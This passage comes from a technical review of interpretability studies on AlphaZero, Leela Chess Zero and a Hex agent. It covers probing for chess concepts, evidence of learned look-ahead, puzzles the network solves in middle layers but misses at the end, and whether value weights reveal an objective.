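The main patterns probably extend beyond one network, since a second AlphaZero training run gave similar results. DeepMind has not released AlphaZero, so Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, repeated part of the study on Leela Chess Zero networks with nearly the same architecture. They probed for eight concepts, including mate threats and capturable queens, and also got similar results.

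### Where the probe disagrees with Stockfish

McGrath and colleagues also examined the errors of the layer-10 probe for Stockfish's total score in the fully trained network. They picked out the worst 0.05 per cent of its errors on 30,000 test positions. In 12 of these cases, the probe's prediction was more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen, typically in the middle of a queen exchange.

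Suppose Black's queen has just taken White's, and White can recapture. Counting the pieces at that moment puts White a queen behind, but one move later the sides are level again. Unlike Stockfish's score, the probe's prediction takes the recapture into account.

McGrath and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two engines search. Stockfish continues its search through a sequence of captures, so it never evaluates a position halfway through one. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway and rely on the network's value estimate, which will be poor unless the network takes the recapture into account.

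Twelve positions is a small sample, and people can find a pattern in almost any dozen chess positions. But McGrath and colleagues tried this combination of concept, layer and training step first, and they didn't adjust the cutoff. The pattern of errors also makes sense, because the probe they trained to reproduce Stockfish's score failed where that score is a bad guide to who is winning. The activations apparently contain something closer to the likely result than to Stockfish's score.

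### Two readings of a failed probe

If a probe for "queen on c4" fails, the network either lacks the information or encodes it in a form the probe can't detect. A probe for an evaluative concept such as "threats" can also fail because the network represents the same facts as Stockfish but weighs them differently. Stockfish's threats term combines facts about which pieces are under attack and by what with its programmers' opinion of how much each fact matters.

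Imagine a game with only two kinds of threat, A and B, which vary independently and by the same amount. The engine scores threats as 3A + B. The network detects both kinds perfectly, but its later layers keep only its own total, A + 3B. The correlation between the two totals is

(3·1 + 1·3) / (√10 · √10) = 0.6

so the best linear probe for the engine's term gets an r² of 0.6², or 0.36. Someone who saw only this score might conclude that the network is bad at spotting threats. If the network had kept A and B separate, the probe could have combined them in the engine's proportions and scored 1. A score that falls in the later layers may therefore mean that the network has merged the ingredients into a judgement of its own.

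The penalty on large weights can also lower a score. Suppose the network marks a capturable queen with a positive number on the queen's square. A complete probe would need a weight for each of the 64 squares, but the penalty may leave weights only for the squares where queens are most often captured. The probe would then miss capturable queens on other squares. Many low-scoring concepts involve pawns, and McGrath and colleagues suspect this penalty is the cause, since there are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces.

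Stockfish's newer neural network seems to weigh king safety differently from the engine's hand-written evaluation. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, compared the two on 100,000 positions. A weighted sum of the hand-written terms explained less than half of the variation in the network's evaluations. They also estimated that king safety added 0.086 to r² in explaining the hand-written evaluation, but only 0.019 in explaining the network's.

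Those numbers suggest that the network gives little weight to king safety. Pálsson and Björnsson then looked at positions where the two evaluations disagreed about which side had a clear advantage. The hand-written evaluation often overestimated the danger when a rook or queen could immediately attack the king, and the network's was more realistic. They conclude that the network has learned its own, better way to evaluate king safety. That conclusion comes from inspecting selected positions, so it is less secure than the numbers, but it shows how misleading the low score could be.

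Probing for an objective has the same ambiguity, because an objective is also evaluative. If a researcher guesses that a network maximises material and their probe gets an r² of 0.4, they can't tell whether the guess is entirely wrong or only uses the wrong piece values.

### Predicting the value estimate from concepts

McGrath and colleagues also worked in the other direction. Instead of predicting concepts from activations, they predicted the value head's output from a list of concepts:

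v̂ = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

The c's are the concept scores for a position, the w's are their weights, and b is a constant. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and the value head also ends with it. They chose the weights that minimized the average gap between v̂ and the network's actual value estimate v over 100,000 positions. They repeated this at many points in training.

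In one version, the only concepts were the differences between the two sides in the numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. After 128,000 training steps, the weights settled close to the usual chess-book values of 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. AlphaZero had never received these values.

These weights describe positions in general and can give a badly wrong prediction for a particular one. In the chess position described at the beginning, White has an extra pawn and an extra rook, and Black has an extra queen. With the textbook values, the sum is 1 + 5 − 9, or −3. If each point counted for 0.2 inside the tanh, the prediction would be about −0.54, a likely loss for White. But White can mate at once, so an accurate value estimate is close to +1. AlphaZero's value head must therefore do more than count pieces.

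The second version used six of Stockfish's terms, scaled so that their weights were comparable. The published version of the study tracks how the weights changed over training:

| Training steps | Weights in the prediction of the value estimate |
|---|---|
| 0 | None differs reliably from zero |
| 2,000 | Material and space differ from zero |
| After 8,000 | King safety, threats and mobility also differ from zero |
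| From 32,000 | King safety, threats and mobility grow substantially; imbalance gets a small weight that soon returns to about zero |

The near-zero weight for imbalance agrees with the probes, which could decode imbalance from early layers but not from the last one, which feeds the value head. Stockfish's material score also becomes harder to decode in the later layers, even though material is an important predictor of the value estimate. Both can be true because material can affect the estimate through an earlier calculation, after which the last layer needs only the result.

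The order in the table also matches how AlphaZero played. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of McGrath's co-authors, compared versions from different stages of training before seeing the other results. He judged that the version at 16,000 steps had only a crude grasp of material. That version lost all 100 games against the one at 32,000 steps. Between 32,000 and 64,000 steps, the main improvement he saw was in king safety. This match makes it more plausible that the weights reflect something that affects AlphaZero's moves, but doesn't prove it, because most of the network's abilities were improving at the same time.

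The exact weights depend on the researchers' choices. When they minimised squared errors instead of absolute ones, the piece values were systematically too low. The concepts also overlap. A player with more space usually has more mobile pieces, so the weight on mobility depends on whether the list of concepts includes space.

### Why a weight on queens isn't a desire for queens

It is tempting to treat these weights as a list of what AlphaZero wants, with a queen nine times as desirable as a pawn. But training only makes the value head forecast results, by reducing (z − v)². Suppose that games from some position end in a win 70 per cent of the time, a draw 20 per cent and a loss 10 per cent. The average penalty is then

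0.7(1 − v)² + 0.2v² + 0.1(−1 − v)²

which is smallest at v = 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, the average result. The calculation would be the same for someone who didn't care who won. A large weight on queens means that, in the value head's forecasts, having an extra queen goes with winning.

A network trained only to predict the results of AlphaZero's games would never choose a move, yet it would give queens about the same weight as AlphaZero's value estimate does. Nobody would say that this network wants queens, so that weight can't show that AlphaZero's network wants them either.

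Changing the rules of chess changes the values of the pieces. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, trained AlphaZero from scratch on nine variants of chess. In one, pawns can advance two squares from anywhere on the board, and in another, players can capture their own pieces. The piece values estimated from 10,000 games of each variant differed between variants. The reward stayed the same, at +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but the rule changes made the pieces more or less useful for winning.

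The network could still have learned to favor material for its own sake. The value weights can't show whether it has, because an accurate forecaster would have the same weights either way. Better evidence would come from the moves chosen in positions where taking material lowers the chance of winning. Even then, a researcher would have to separate the network's contribution from that of the search program, which is coded to favor high values.

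The moves to which the policy head gives the highest probability are no more reliable as a guide to the network's objective. McGrath and colleagues compared four training runs on the Ruy Lopez, a common chess opening, at a point where many experts consider two of Black's replies equally good. Two of the networks gave about 90 per cent of the probability to moving the knight to f6, while the other two gave a similar share to moving a pawn to a6. All four had the same training objective, so a strong preference between moves can evidently reflect chance events in training more than any difference in objective.

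### Hex: representing a concept and using it

McGrath and colleagues showed which concepts a probe can find, but not which ones matter to AlphaZero's play. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, measured the two separately in Hex, a game where two players take turns filling cells and each tries to build an unbroken chain between two opposite sides of the board. They studied an AlphaZero-style agent that another researcher had trained on a 9×9 board.

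The concepts were nine patterns that Hex players learn. In a *bridge*, for example, two pieces of the same colour have two empty cells between them, and the player can connect the pieces by filling either cell. If the opponent fills one, the player can fill the other. A *dead cell* is an empty cell that can't affect the result, whoever fills it.

For each concept, Lovering and colleagues trained linear probes on 2,500 boards. As a control, they also trained probes on the same boards with the cells of every board rearranged in one fixed way, which kept the information but destroyed the patterns. They then tested the agent's play on 100 boards per concept. On a bridge board, the opponent attacks the bridge, and the agent wins only if it replies correctly. For dead cells, they let the agent continue playing against itself and checked whether it wasted a move by filling one.

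By the end of training, the agent could use all the connecting patterns to win. Its play began to improve before the probes' accuracy did. Lovering and colleagues think that the search first finds the right replies by trying out moves, and that the policy head then learns to imitate the search, which brings the concept into the network's activations. For part of training, the whole system could exploit a bridge even though a probe of the network alone found little sign of one.

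Dead cells were harder to decode than the connecting patterns, and the fully trained agent still filled them in 25 per cent of the tests. Lovering and colleagues suggest that the agent has no reason to avoid a wasted move when it doesn't change who wins. This is a rare hint about the agent's objective, because an agent that aimed to win quickly would presumably avoid such moves. But the agent may instead fail to recognise dead cells. Testing it in positions where a single wasted move loses the game would help to show which explanation is right.

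Lovering and colleagues did not check whether the agent plays the wrong reply on the same boards where the network fails to represent the bridge, and they didn't edit the activations, so their tests don't connect what the network represents to how the agent plays. For chess, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) takes the move probabilities that each layer of a network would produce and calculates how those moves would change Stockfish's evaluation terms on average. This shows which concepts a layer's moves tend to increase, whether or not a probe can find them. However, a move chosen for another reason can also increase king safety, so an increase alone doesn't establish that king safety is part of the network's objective.

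### Concepts beyond human chess knowledge

All of these methods start from a concept that humans have already named, and may therefore miss much of what AlphaZero's later layers do. The scores for most concepts level off after about layer 10, so McGrath and colleagues suggest that the remaining layers either select moves or compute features that weren't on their list.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for such features without human labels. They used AlphaZero's own search to supply the comparisons. From a given position, the search finds a preferred line of play and rejects others. Let z⁺ₜ be the network's activations after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ the activations after t moves of a clearly worse one. They looked for a vector v, with as few non-zero weights as possible,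 such that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

A vector like this stands for something that the preferred line has more of. Reversing the inequality finds something that the preferred line avoids.

Most of the vectors the researchers found were of little use, so they filtered them. For each vector, they collected positions in which it separated good lines from bad. They then took an earlier version of AlphaZero that usually chose different moves in those positions and trained it on some of them. They counted the concept as teachable if this version also improved on the remaining positions, and by more than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. A second filter kept only the concepts that could be reconstructed better from activations in AlphaZero's games than from activations in human games.

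Schut and colleagues showed the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Before studying AlphaZero's solutions, the grandmasters chose AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles. Afterwards, they chose it in 24 of 51 new puzzles based on the same concepts, and all four improved. The sample is tiny, and no comparison group studied other AlphaZero games. The new puzzles may have been easier, and the grandmasters may just have learned to expect strange moves.

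In a puzzle that illustrates such a concept, AlphaZero, playing White, moves a bishop to g5, which provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn on h6, and then retreats the bishop to e3. The grandmaster moved the bishop straight to e3. A few moves later, AlphaZero gives up its queen, worth 9 points by the textbook values, for a knight and a bishop worth 6 together. White stands better after this exchange because the pawn's move to h6 has weakened Black's king, and would be losing if the pawn had not moved.

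Provoking the pawn to h6 is a means of winning. Schut and colleagues distinguish such instrumental goals, which change from position to position, from the constant terminal goal of getting the best result. Their method suits instrumental goals. If every position's activations contained the same component g, standing for "win the game", then g would appear in both z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ and cancel out, because the condition on v depends only on their difference. The method could pick up a direction that tracks the value estimate, because the search prefers lines with high values, but that direction would again be a forecast of the result.

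If the network evaluates positions partly by concepts that no human has named, a regression that predicts its value estimate from a weighted sum of Stockfish's terms will miss part of the evaluation, however carefully researchers fit it.

### Do human concepts fade in deeper layers?

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that the early layers of a chess-playing transformer represent chess much as humans do, and that its deeper layers drift towards "alien" representations. The transformer (the same type of network as Othello-GPT) has 270 million weights and plays at grandmaster level without search. They probed it for six strategic concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to dislodge). In the early layers, the probes could tell whether a position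 illustrated a concept with up to 85 per cent accuracy. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy was typically between 50 and 65 per cent, where guessing would get 50.

The decline may have more to do with where the probes read the network. The input is a position written as text, followed by a candidate move, and is split into 79 tokens, each with its own activations at every layer. Two of the three probes read only the last token, from which the network computes its output. By layer 15, that token may contain little except what the output requires, while the tokens that describe the board still carry information about the centre. Nagar and Tan's noughts-and-crosses model showed how much the choice of token and layer can matter.

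The third probe reads all 79 tokens, and its accuracy also falls with depth, which counts against this explanation. But it was a poor probe to begin with, as the results on ordinary chess positions show:

| Concept | Sparse vector (last token) | Logistic regression (last token) | Small network (all tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre control | 77% | 71% | 57% |
| Knight outposts | 84% | 80% | 62% |
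| Central pawn play | 86% | 82% | 67% |

This probe first blends the 79 tokens into one, using a single weight for each token, so it can't take one feature from the token for e4 and a different feature from the token for d5. Its performance starts so close to chance that it can fall only slightly, and the probe therefore can't show whether the information is still there.

The high scores in the early layers also need checking. Two of the six concepts are about advancing pawns on one side of the board, and the input includes the move the network chose. If that move is a pawn advance on the relevant side, a probe might succeed just by detecting the move. Lomasov and colleagues don't report probes on the raw input or on a network with random weights, which would show how much of the 85 per cent comes from such shortcuts.

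They also tested probes trained on ordinary chess on Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns. Accuracy for knight outposts fell from 84 to 72 per cent. They take this as evidence that the network relies on memorised patterns, but the drop could also come from the probes, which had not been trained on such positions. Probes trained on Chess960 alone did no better on several concepts, but they had only 240 training positions, 40 for each concept.

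AlphaZero doesn't show the same general decline. McGrath and colleagues' probes, which had access to the activations for all 64 squares, could decode most concepts about as well from the late layers as from the middle ones. Only some concepts, such as threats and imbalance, became harder to decode. The two studies used different networks and concepts, so the transformer may really differ from AlphaZero.

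Where concepts fade, the network may be combining them into a judgement about a move, after which it no longer needs them separately. The same fading would occur in a network that judges moves exactly as a human expert does, so it isn't by itself evidence that the network thinks differently from humans. If this explanation is right, the quality of the candidate move should become easier to decode over the same layers in which knight outposts become harder to decode. Lomasov and colleagues don't report a probe for move quality.

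## Leela Chess Zero: a network that finds the winning move and plays another

The Leela Chess Zero network that researchers have examined most closely is a transformer, so its attention heads can carry information between any two squares in a single layer, while AlphaZero's network needs several layers to carry it across the board. The Leela network has 15 layers, each with 24 heads, and at each layer it keeps 768 activations for every square, just as a language model keeps separate activations for every token.

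Leela's policy head scores a move using the last layer's activations on only two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on. Any information that favours moving a knight to g6 must therefore reach g6 or the knight's starting square by the last layer, which gives researchers a good idea of where to look. The value head combines the activations on all 64 squares and outputs separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss.

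The network normally guides a tree search, as AlphaZero's does, but it also plays well alone. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) report in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that it has a Lichess rating above 2600 without search. Human players and hand-written engines of that strength calculate several moves ahead. Jenner and colleagues wanted to know whether the network does this too or relies on rules of thumb about the current position.

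### Signs of look-ahead

In one puzzle, White wins by moving a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. If the network considers the rook move when it chooses the knight move, the information it stores at h4 should affect that choice.

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that the network solves but a smaller, weaker Leela network doesn't. For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered copy of the position, for example by adding or removing a piece. They used only alterations that affected the stronger network's choice a lot and the weaker one's only a little. Such an alteration probably changes something that simple rules of thumb miss.

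They then used activation patching to replace the puzzle's activations with those from the altered copy, one square and one layer at a time. They measured the effect on the log odds of the correct move, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the move's probability. In the example, the alteration is on h6. Replacing the activations for h6 has the largest effect in the early layers, while replacing those for h4 has the largest effect in the middle layers and those for g6 near the end.

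The pattern holds across the puzzles. At layer 10, replacing the activations on the square where the follow-up move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a move's probability from 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Jenner and colleagues compared this with the squares that were neither altered nor the landing square of either move. Replacing the activations on even the most influential of those in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

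If information about the rook move starts on h4 and the choice of the knight move depends on g6, some part of the network must carry that information between the two squares. The best candidate is head 12 in layer 12. An attention head computes a table of 64 × 64 numbers, which set how much information each square takes from every other square. In 29.8 per cent of the puzzles, the largest of this head's 4,096 numbers was the one linking the follow-up move's landing square to the first move's. Setting that number to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 to zero together had a much smaller effect.

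Other heads seem to compute what the follow-up move would achieve. Jenner and colleagues found 78 heads whose attention follows the way a knight, bishop or rook moves. In the example, their test would block the rook heads from carrying information out of h4, except back to the rook's current square. The network could then still represent the rook's move to h4, but could not easily use the fact that a rook there gives mate. In 60 per cent of the puzzles they tested this way, the log odds fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

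Finally, they trained a probe to find the follow-up move. For each square y, it computes

score(y) = (U a_y) · (V a_g) + c

where a_y holds the activations on y, a_g holds those on the first move's landing square (g6 in the example), and U, V and c are learned. The highest score marks the predicted landing square of the follow-up. After layer 12, the probe was right 92 per cent of the time, against 15 per cent on a network with random weights. The test favours the probe, since every puzzle has one clear line of play and the network solves all of them.

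Jenner told Filan (2024), in *38.3*, an episode of the AI-safety podcast AXRP, that the probe alone would have been only suggestive. Subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often spoils the network's play, but so do similar random changes, and the team had no edit that made the network switch to a specific other move. The attention and patching experiments are stronger evidence that the network uses information about the follow-up. Their effects vary, though, and some puzzles show none even after the filtering.

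### Longer lines, and the case against search

Search compares several lines of play, so looking ahead along one line does not amount to search. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) tested whether the same network represents longer lines and alternative ones. Using patching and probing, Cruz found traces of the player's third and fourth moves in the winning line, although the probe for the fourth move was only slightly better than one on a random network.

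On 609 puzzles with an alternative line, Cruz altered squares that mattered to one line and patched the results into the network, which often switched to the other line. Jenner told Filan about a similar result from a few positions with two ways to start a mating attack. The value estimate stayed high when one attack was interfered with but fell when both were, as if the network's evaluation took the better of the two. Jenner's team never tested this systematically.

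The mechanism also depends on the type of puzzle. Cruz found that head 12 in layer 12 matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, as in the knight sacrifice on g6. It matters much less when the moves all land on different squares. Probes can decode the opponent's replies, but patching the squares where those replies land has no significant direct effect, much as in the object-counting network.

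A critic commenting on Jenner's 2024 post about the project, also titled *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, suggested that the network has instead learned to recognise patterns that span several moves. It might learn that a knight move to g6 tends to work when the enemy king is in the corner and a rook can reach the h-file. It would also learn exceptions, such as when a black bishop can drop back to h6 and block the mate. Such a network would also need information about h4, so patching h4 would give the same result. Positions unlike any in training could distinguish the two explanations, because a general procedure for looking ahead should still work there, while a stock of patterns should not.

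Jenner replied that the two explanations lie on a spectrum from memorised positions to a fully general algorithm, and placed Leela somewhere in the middle. The same attention heads are involved in a wide range of positions, which is evidence against the network having memorised a separate pattern for each.

In September 2024 the critic published a test of whether the network plays the first move of a mating combination because it has found the mate. If so, its value head should also give a high probability of winning. On 1,895 composed chess problems, each with a single winning move, the network chose the right move a little over half the time. The value head's average win probability was about 40 per cent for the mates the network solved and 30 per cent for those it missed, and didn't vary with the length of the mate. The critic concluded that deliberate calculation explains little of the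 network's success. Jenner thought these problems were so hard that the network often gets the first move right without recognising why it works, and agreed that look-ahead might account for only a small part of Leela's strength.

Neither of them claimed to have found the network's objective. Jenner wrote in the post that he had not expected to find one stored in a compact form, and argued that a network could search using chess-specific rules of thumb without representing the aim of winning anywhere. A commenter hoped that reading a system's planned moves could reveal its intentions even without such a representation. Jenner answered that the results would not show whether Leela is trying to win or pursuing something else that usually accompanies winning.

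### A move choice from every layer

The 2024 experiments used only puzzles that the network solves. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, revised in 2026), Elias Sandmann, Sebastian Lapuschkin and Wojciech Samek studied puzzles that the network gets wrong and found that many of the right answers appear partway through it.

To see this, they had to get a choice of move out of layers that don't normally produce one. Each layer has an attention step followed by a feed-forward step, which processes each square separately. Leaving out some detail, both steps update the activations x in the same way:

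x ← N(αx + f(x))

Here f(x) is what the step adds, α is a constant of about 2.34, and N rescales the result. To read layer k, Sandmann and colleagues set f to zero in every later layer, keep the rescaling, and pass the output to the ordinary policy head. This gives a full set of move probabilities based only on what the network has computed through layer k. The general technique is called the logit lens.

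The policy head produced recognisable chess when applied to earlier layers, even though it was trained only on the last one. In a tournament between the layers, numbered 0 to 14, a policy read from the input alone was rated 351. Layer 5 reached 993, layer 10 reached 1082, layer 13 reached 1670 and the complete network reached 2268.

The top-ranked move can change several times between the input and the final layer. In one puzzle, Black wins by sacrificing a knight on g3. Queen moves rank highest in the reading from the input, and captures rank highest in the first few layers. The sacrifice ranks first at layer 6, with 27 per cent. By layer 9 a queen check that loses the queen has overtaken it, and at layer 12 a rook move leads with 52 per cent. The final layer gives the sacrifice 88 per cent.

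Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle *forgotten* if the correct move is the network's top choice at some intermediate layer but not at the last one. They filtered the Lichess puzzles much as Jenner and colleagues had, and also required the network to assign more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier moves had been played. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solves under similar filtering.

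About 77 per cent of the correct moves in these puzzles give check and 78 per cent are captures, and 87 per cent of the puzzles involve a sacrifice at some point. The network instead plays a quiet move in 68.3 per cent of cases. Nearly half the forgotten solutions end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two.

One of the 15 layers might pick the right move by chance, especially since the early layers tend to pick captures. So the researchers repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the follow-up move's landing square again had an unusually large effect. The probe found that square with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent on solved puzzles. By their measure, look-ahead was present in 86 per cent of the forgotten puzzles they patched.

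The researchers also tested whether the intermediate answer depends on look-ahead. They took the puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move ranked first at the second-to-last layer, then zeroed the one number in head 12 of layer 12 that links the follow-up move to the first move. The correct move lost first place in 29.9 per cent of these puzzles, and in 44.4 per cent when they also cut the corresponding link in a head in layer 13. Zeroing the other 4,095 numbers in head 12 together displaced the correct move in 9.8 per cent.

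Sandmann and colleagues treat these figures as lower bounds, because the information can take other routes. They show that look-ahead helps produce a good share of the intermediate solutions. For the rest, a rule of thumb such as "try the check" may have been enough. The claim that the network computes the solution and then discards it is therefore better supported for some forgotten puzzles than for others.

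### What the value head gives before and after the move

For each forgotten puzzle, the researchers ran the network on the position after the correct move and on the position after the policy's top move. In 97.0 per cent of the puzzles, the value head estimated a higher chance of winning for the player after the correct move.

The network receives the board as input, the follow-up move can often be decoded from its activations, and its value head rates the position after the winning move above the position after the move it plays. Its policy still ranks that other move first. A researcher who had decoded all three and expected the network to play the move with the best evaluation would have predicted the wrong move in almost all of these positions.

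It is tempting to conclude that the network knows it is making a mistake. The 97.0 per cent doesn't show that, because it comes from running the network again on positions that have not yet arisen when it has to choose. On the puzzle position itself, the value head gives no sign of a win:

| Average win probability | Before the move | After the correct move |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten puzzles | 21.6% | 75.6% |
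| Solved puzzles | 63.0% | 88.6% |

On the same input, the policy and value heads give consistent outputs. The policy head assigns the winning move a low probability, and the value head assigns a draw the highest probability.

The size of the value estimate also fits the policy's choices. If V forecasts the outcome of the network's own play, the value of a position s should be close to the average value after each possible move m, weighted by the probability π that the policy gives the move:

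V(s) ≈ Σ π(m) · V(s after m)

On forgotten puzzles, the win probability on the left is 21.6 per cent and the sum on the right is 23.0 per cent. The correct move gets 16.9 per cent of the policy's probability on average, and the chance of winning after it is 75.7 per cent, so it contributes about 12.8 of the 23.0 percentage points, more than all the other moves combined.

A good evaluation doesn't by itself determine which move the network chooses. Leela's search program tries candidate moves and compares the resulting value estimates, but nobody has shown that the network does this internally before the policy head produces its output.

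In the critic's test with composed problems, solved and unsolved mates had similar win probabilities. For ordinary puzzles, the table shows a gap of more than 40 percentage points between solved and unsolved positions. The solved puzzles may be easier to evaluate for other reasons, such as material, but the value head seems to register many of the wins that the policy finds.

### Steering against caution

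If look-ahead still works in the forgotten puzzles, something later in the network must displace its result. In 63.4 per cent of these puzzles, the correct move still ranks first after the last layer's attention step but loses first place in the feed-forward step that follows. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a preference for safe play was the cause.

To measure such preferences, they used Stockfish's hand-written terms for king safety and threats. For a concept c and layer ℓ, they define the concept preference as

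Δc_ℓ = Σ π_ℓ(m) · [c(s′) − c(s)]

where π_ℓ(m) is the probability that layer ℓ gives to move m, s is the current position and s′ is the position after m. Suppose a quiet move would raise the player's king safety by 20 hundredths of a pawn and a sacrifice would lower it by 30. A layer that gives the quiet move 0.4 and the sacrifice 0.6 has a preference of 0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 30, or −10. If a later layer gives them 0.8 and 0.2, its preference is +10.

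Across 10,000 positions from games between chess engines, the network's preference for protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats rises in the last few layers, while its preference for making threats and exposing the opponent's king falls.

This trend alone doesn't show that caution causes the network to drop the winning moves, since better moves may simply happen to be safer on average. So the researchers intervened. For each concept and layer, they calculated the direction v in which a small change to the activations would most increase the complete network's concept preference, averaged over many positions. They then added a multiple of it on all 64 squares:

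h′ = h + α · H · v

Here h is a square's activations, H is their typical size at that layer, and v has length 1. This α is the strength of the edit and is unrelated to the constant in the layer update. A negative α reduces the concept's influence on the network.

The best setting made the network less sensitive to the opponent's threats at layer 13, with α at −0.5. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the share solved rose from 88.6 to about 92.5 per cent. The network newly solved 519 puzzles and failed 129 that it had solved before. The edit also recovered 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, which the researchers had not used to choose the setting. Edits along random directions did much worse.

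That is good evidence that directions related to safety affect which move wins out, but weaker evidence that the edit removes what was blocking the solution. With the same edit, the network also solved 34.4 per cent of the general puzzles that no layer had solved, so the edit also helps it find moves that were never ranked first. An edit that made the network favour attacking moves would help with both groups of puzzles, because the solutions are often checks, captures and sacrifices.

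The researchers tested a version of this worry. The Stockfish concepts that best distinguish captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves also tend to work better for steering, with a correlation of 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles. But three of the four safety-related concepts worked clearly better than that relationship predicts. Steering also seems to act where the solutions disappear, because when the researchers made the network more aggressive at layer 2, about three quarters of the gain in the correct move's log odds still arose in the final layer.

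Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that Stockfish's terms are stand-ins for whatever the network represents and capture only what changes after one move. They don't have a detailed account of how the final layer produces its preference for safety. They found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks but ran the causal tests on just one.

### The training target and the search

The policy head learns to imitate the tree search. To test whether the network learned to play safe in these positions because training rewarded it, the researchers ran that search, with its original training settings, on every forgotten puzzle. On average, the search gave 93.1 per cent of its visits to the correct move, which was the most visited move in 99.4 per cent of the puzzles.

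Training on these positions would therefore have pushed the policy towards the solution. In 77.5 per cent of forgotten puzzles, the second-to-last layer is closer to the target than the last layer, as measured by the error formula used in training. The last layer is closer on nearly all the puzzles that the network solves. It seems to improve the policy in most positions and make it worse in some unusual ones, which probably never came up in training.

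The full engine usually corrects the mistake. The table shows the share of forgotten puzzles in which the engine plays the right first move, for different limits on how many positions it can search. In the second row, the engine uses a policy read from the second-to-last layer instead of its normal policy.

| Search budget (positions) | 1 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 800 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
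| Normal policy | 0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 92.0% | 97.8% | 99.1% |
| Second-to-last layer's policy | 43.7% | 75.3% | 86.4% | 94.8% | 98.6% | 99.3% |

With a search budget of one, the engine plays the policy's top move, so the first figure is zero by definition. With a larger budget, the search reaches the position after the correct move, which the value head usually rates highly. The normal policy gives that move a low probability, so the search takes longer to reach the position.

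### A tendency without a clear objective behind it

The network's caution clearly differs from its training objective, which would have favoured the winning move. It is harder to say whether the caution counts as an internal objective. It might under a loose enough definition, because it influences which move the network chooses.

There are reasons to doubt that the network's objective is safety. It does play sacrifices, which appear in 26 per cent of the puzzles it solves in the general set. Researchers have found a direction that shifts its ranking of moves when they intervene on it, but nobody has found a representation of safety that the network itself uses to rank moves. Safe moves also usually help to win, so a network could come to prefer them while learning to predict what a search for winning moves would choose.

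The value head was trained on games in which a search picked the moves, and the search would nearly always find the win in these puzzles. An accurate estimate would therefore be close to a certain win, so the network's average of 21.6 per cent is far too low. The last layer seems not to represent the win, which is different from representing it and choosing a quieter move. Applying the value head to the earlier layers, where the correct move still ranks first, might show whether they represent the win.

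A more direct test would use positions where the value head estimates a high chance of winning but the safest move gives up the win. If the network kept choosing the safest move, a preference for safety over winning would become a more plausible explanation than a rule of thumb that occasionally fails.

### Are any of the network's features evaluative?

All these experiments begin with something that researchers decided to look for. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead trained simpler components to imitate each layer of BT4, a newer Leela network. Each component builds its output from a large dictionary of *features*, of which only 30 are active on any square. To interpret a feature, the researchers examined the positions that activate it most strongly, guessed what it detects, and tested the guess by writing it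 as an explicit rule.

Many of the features the researchers list describe pieces, threats and possible moves. One is active on squares with an enemy knight, and another on squares along a rank that an enemy rook defends. The researchers could trace which features contribute to a move's probability by switching features off and observing the effect.

In one position, White can give checkmate at once by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen. BT4 assigns this move a probability of only 28.8 per cent and prefers a pawn capture on g7, at 35.8 per cent. The mate works because no black rook defends h7. When the researchers activated the "defended by an enemy rook" feature on h7, the probability of the mating move fell to 9.3 per cent.

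Removing White's own pawn on g2, which has no part in the mate, raised the mate's probability to 91.7 per cent. Switching off the feature that detects the pawn had almost the same effect. Lin and colleagues attribute the network's failure to play the mate to giving too much weight to defence. This resembles the caution of a different network in the forgotten puzzles, but the evidence comes from one position, and the explanation depends on the labels they gave to several features. BT4 solves 99.6 per cent of mate-in-one puzzles, so failures like this are rare.

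The features behind competing moves are mostly different. Lin and colleagues took the 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves and found that, on average, only 7 per cent of the combined list was common to both. They take this as a sign that the network processes its candidate moves in parallel. Anyone looking for a single component that compares the moves would therefore have few shared features to start from, although those few could still be important.

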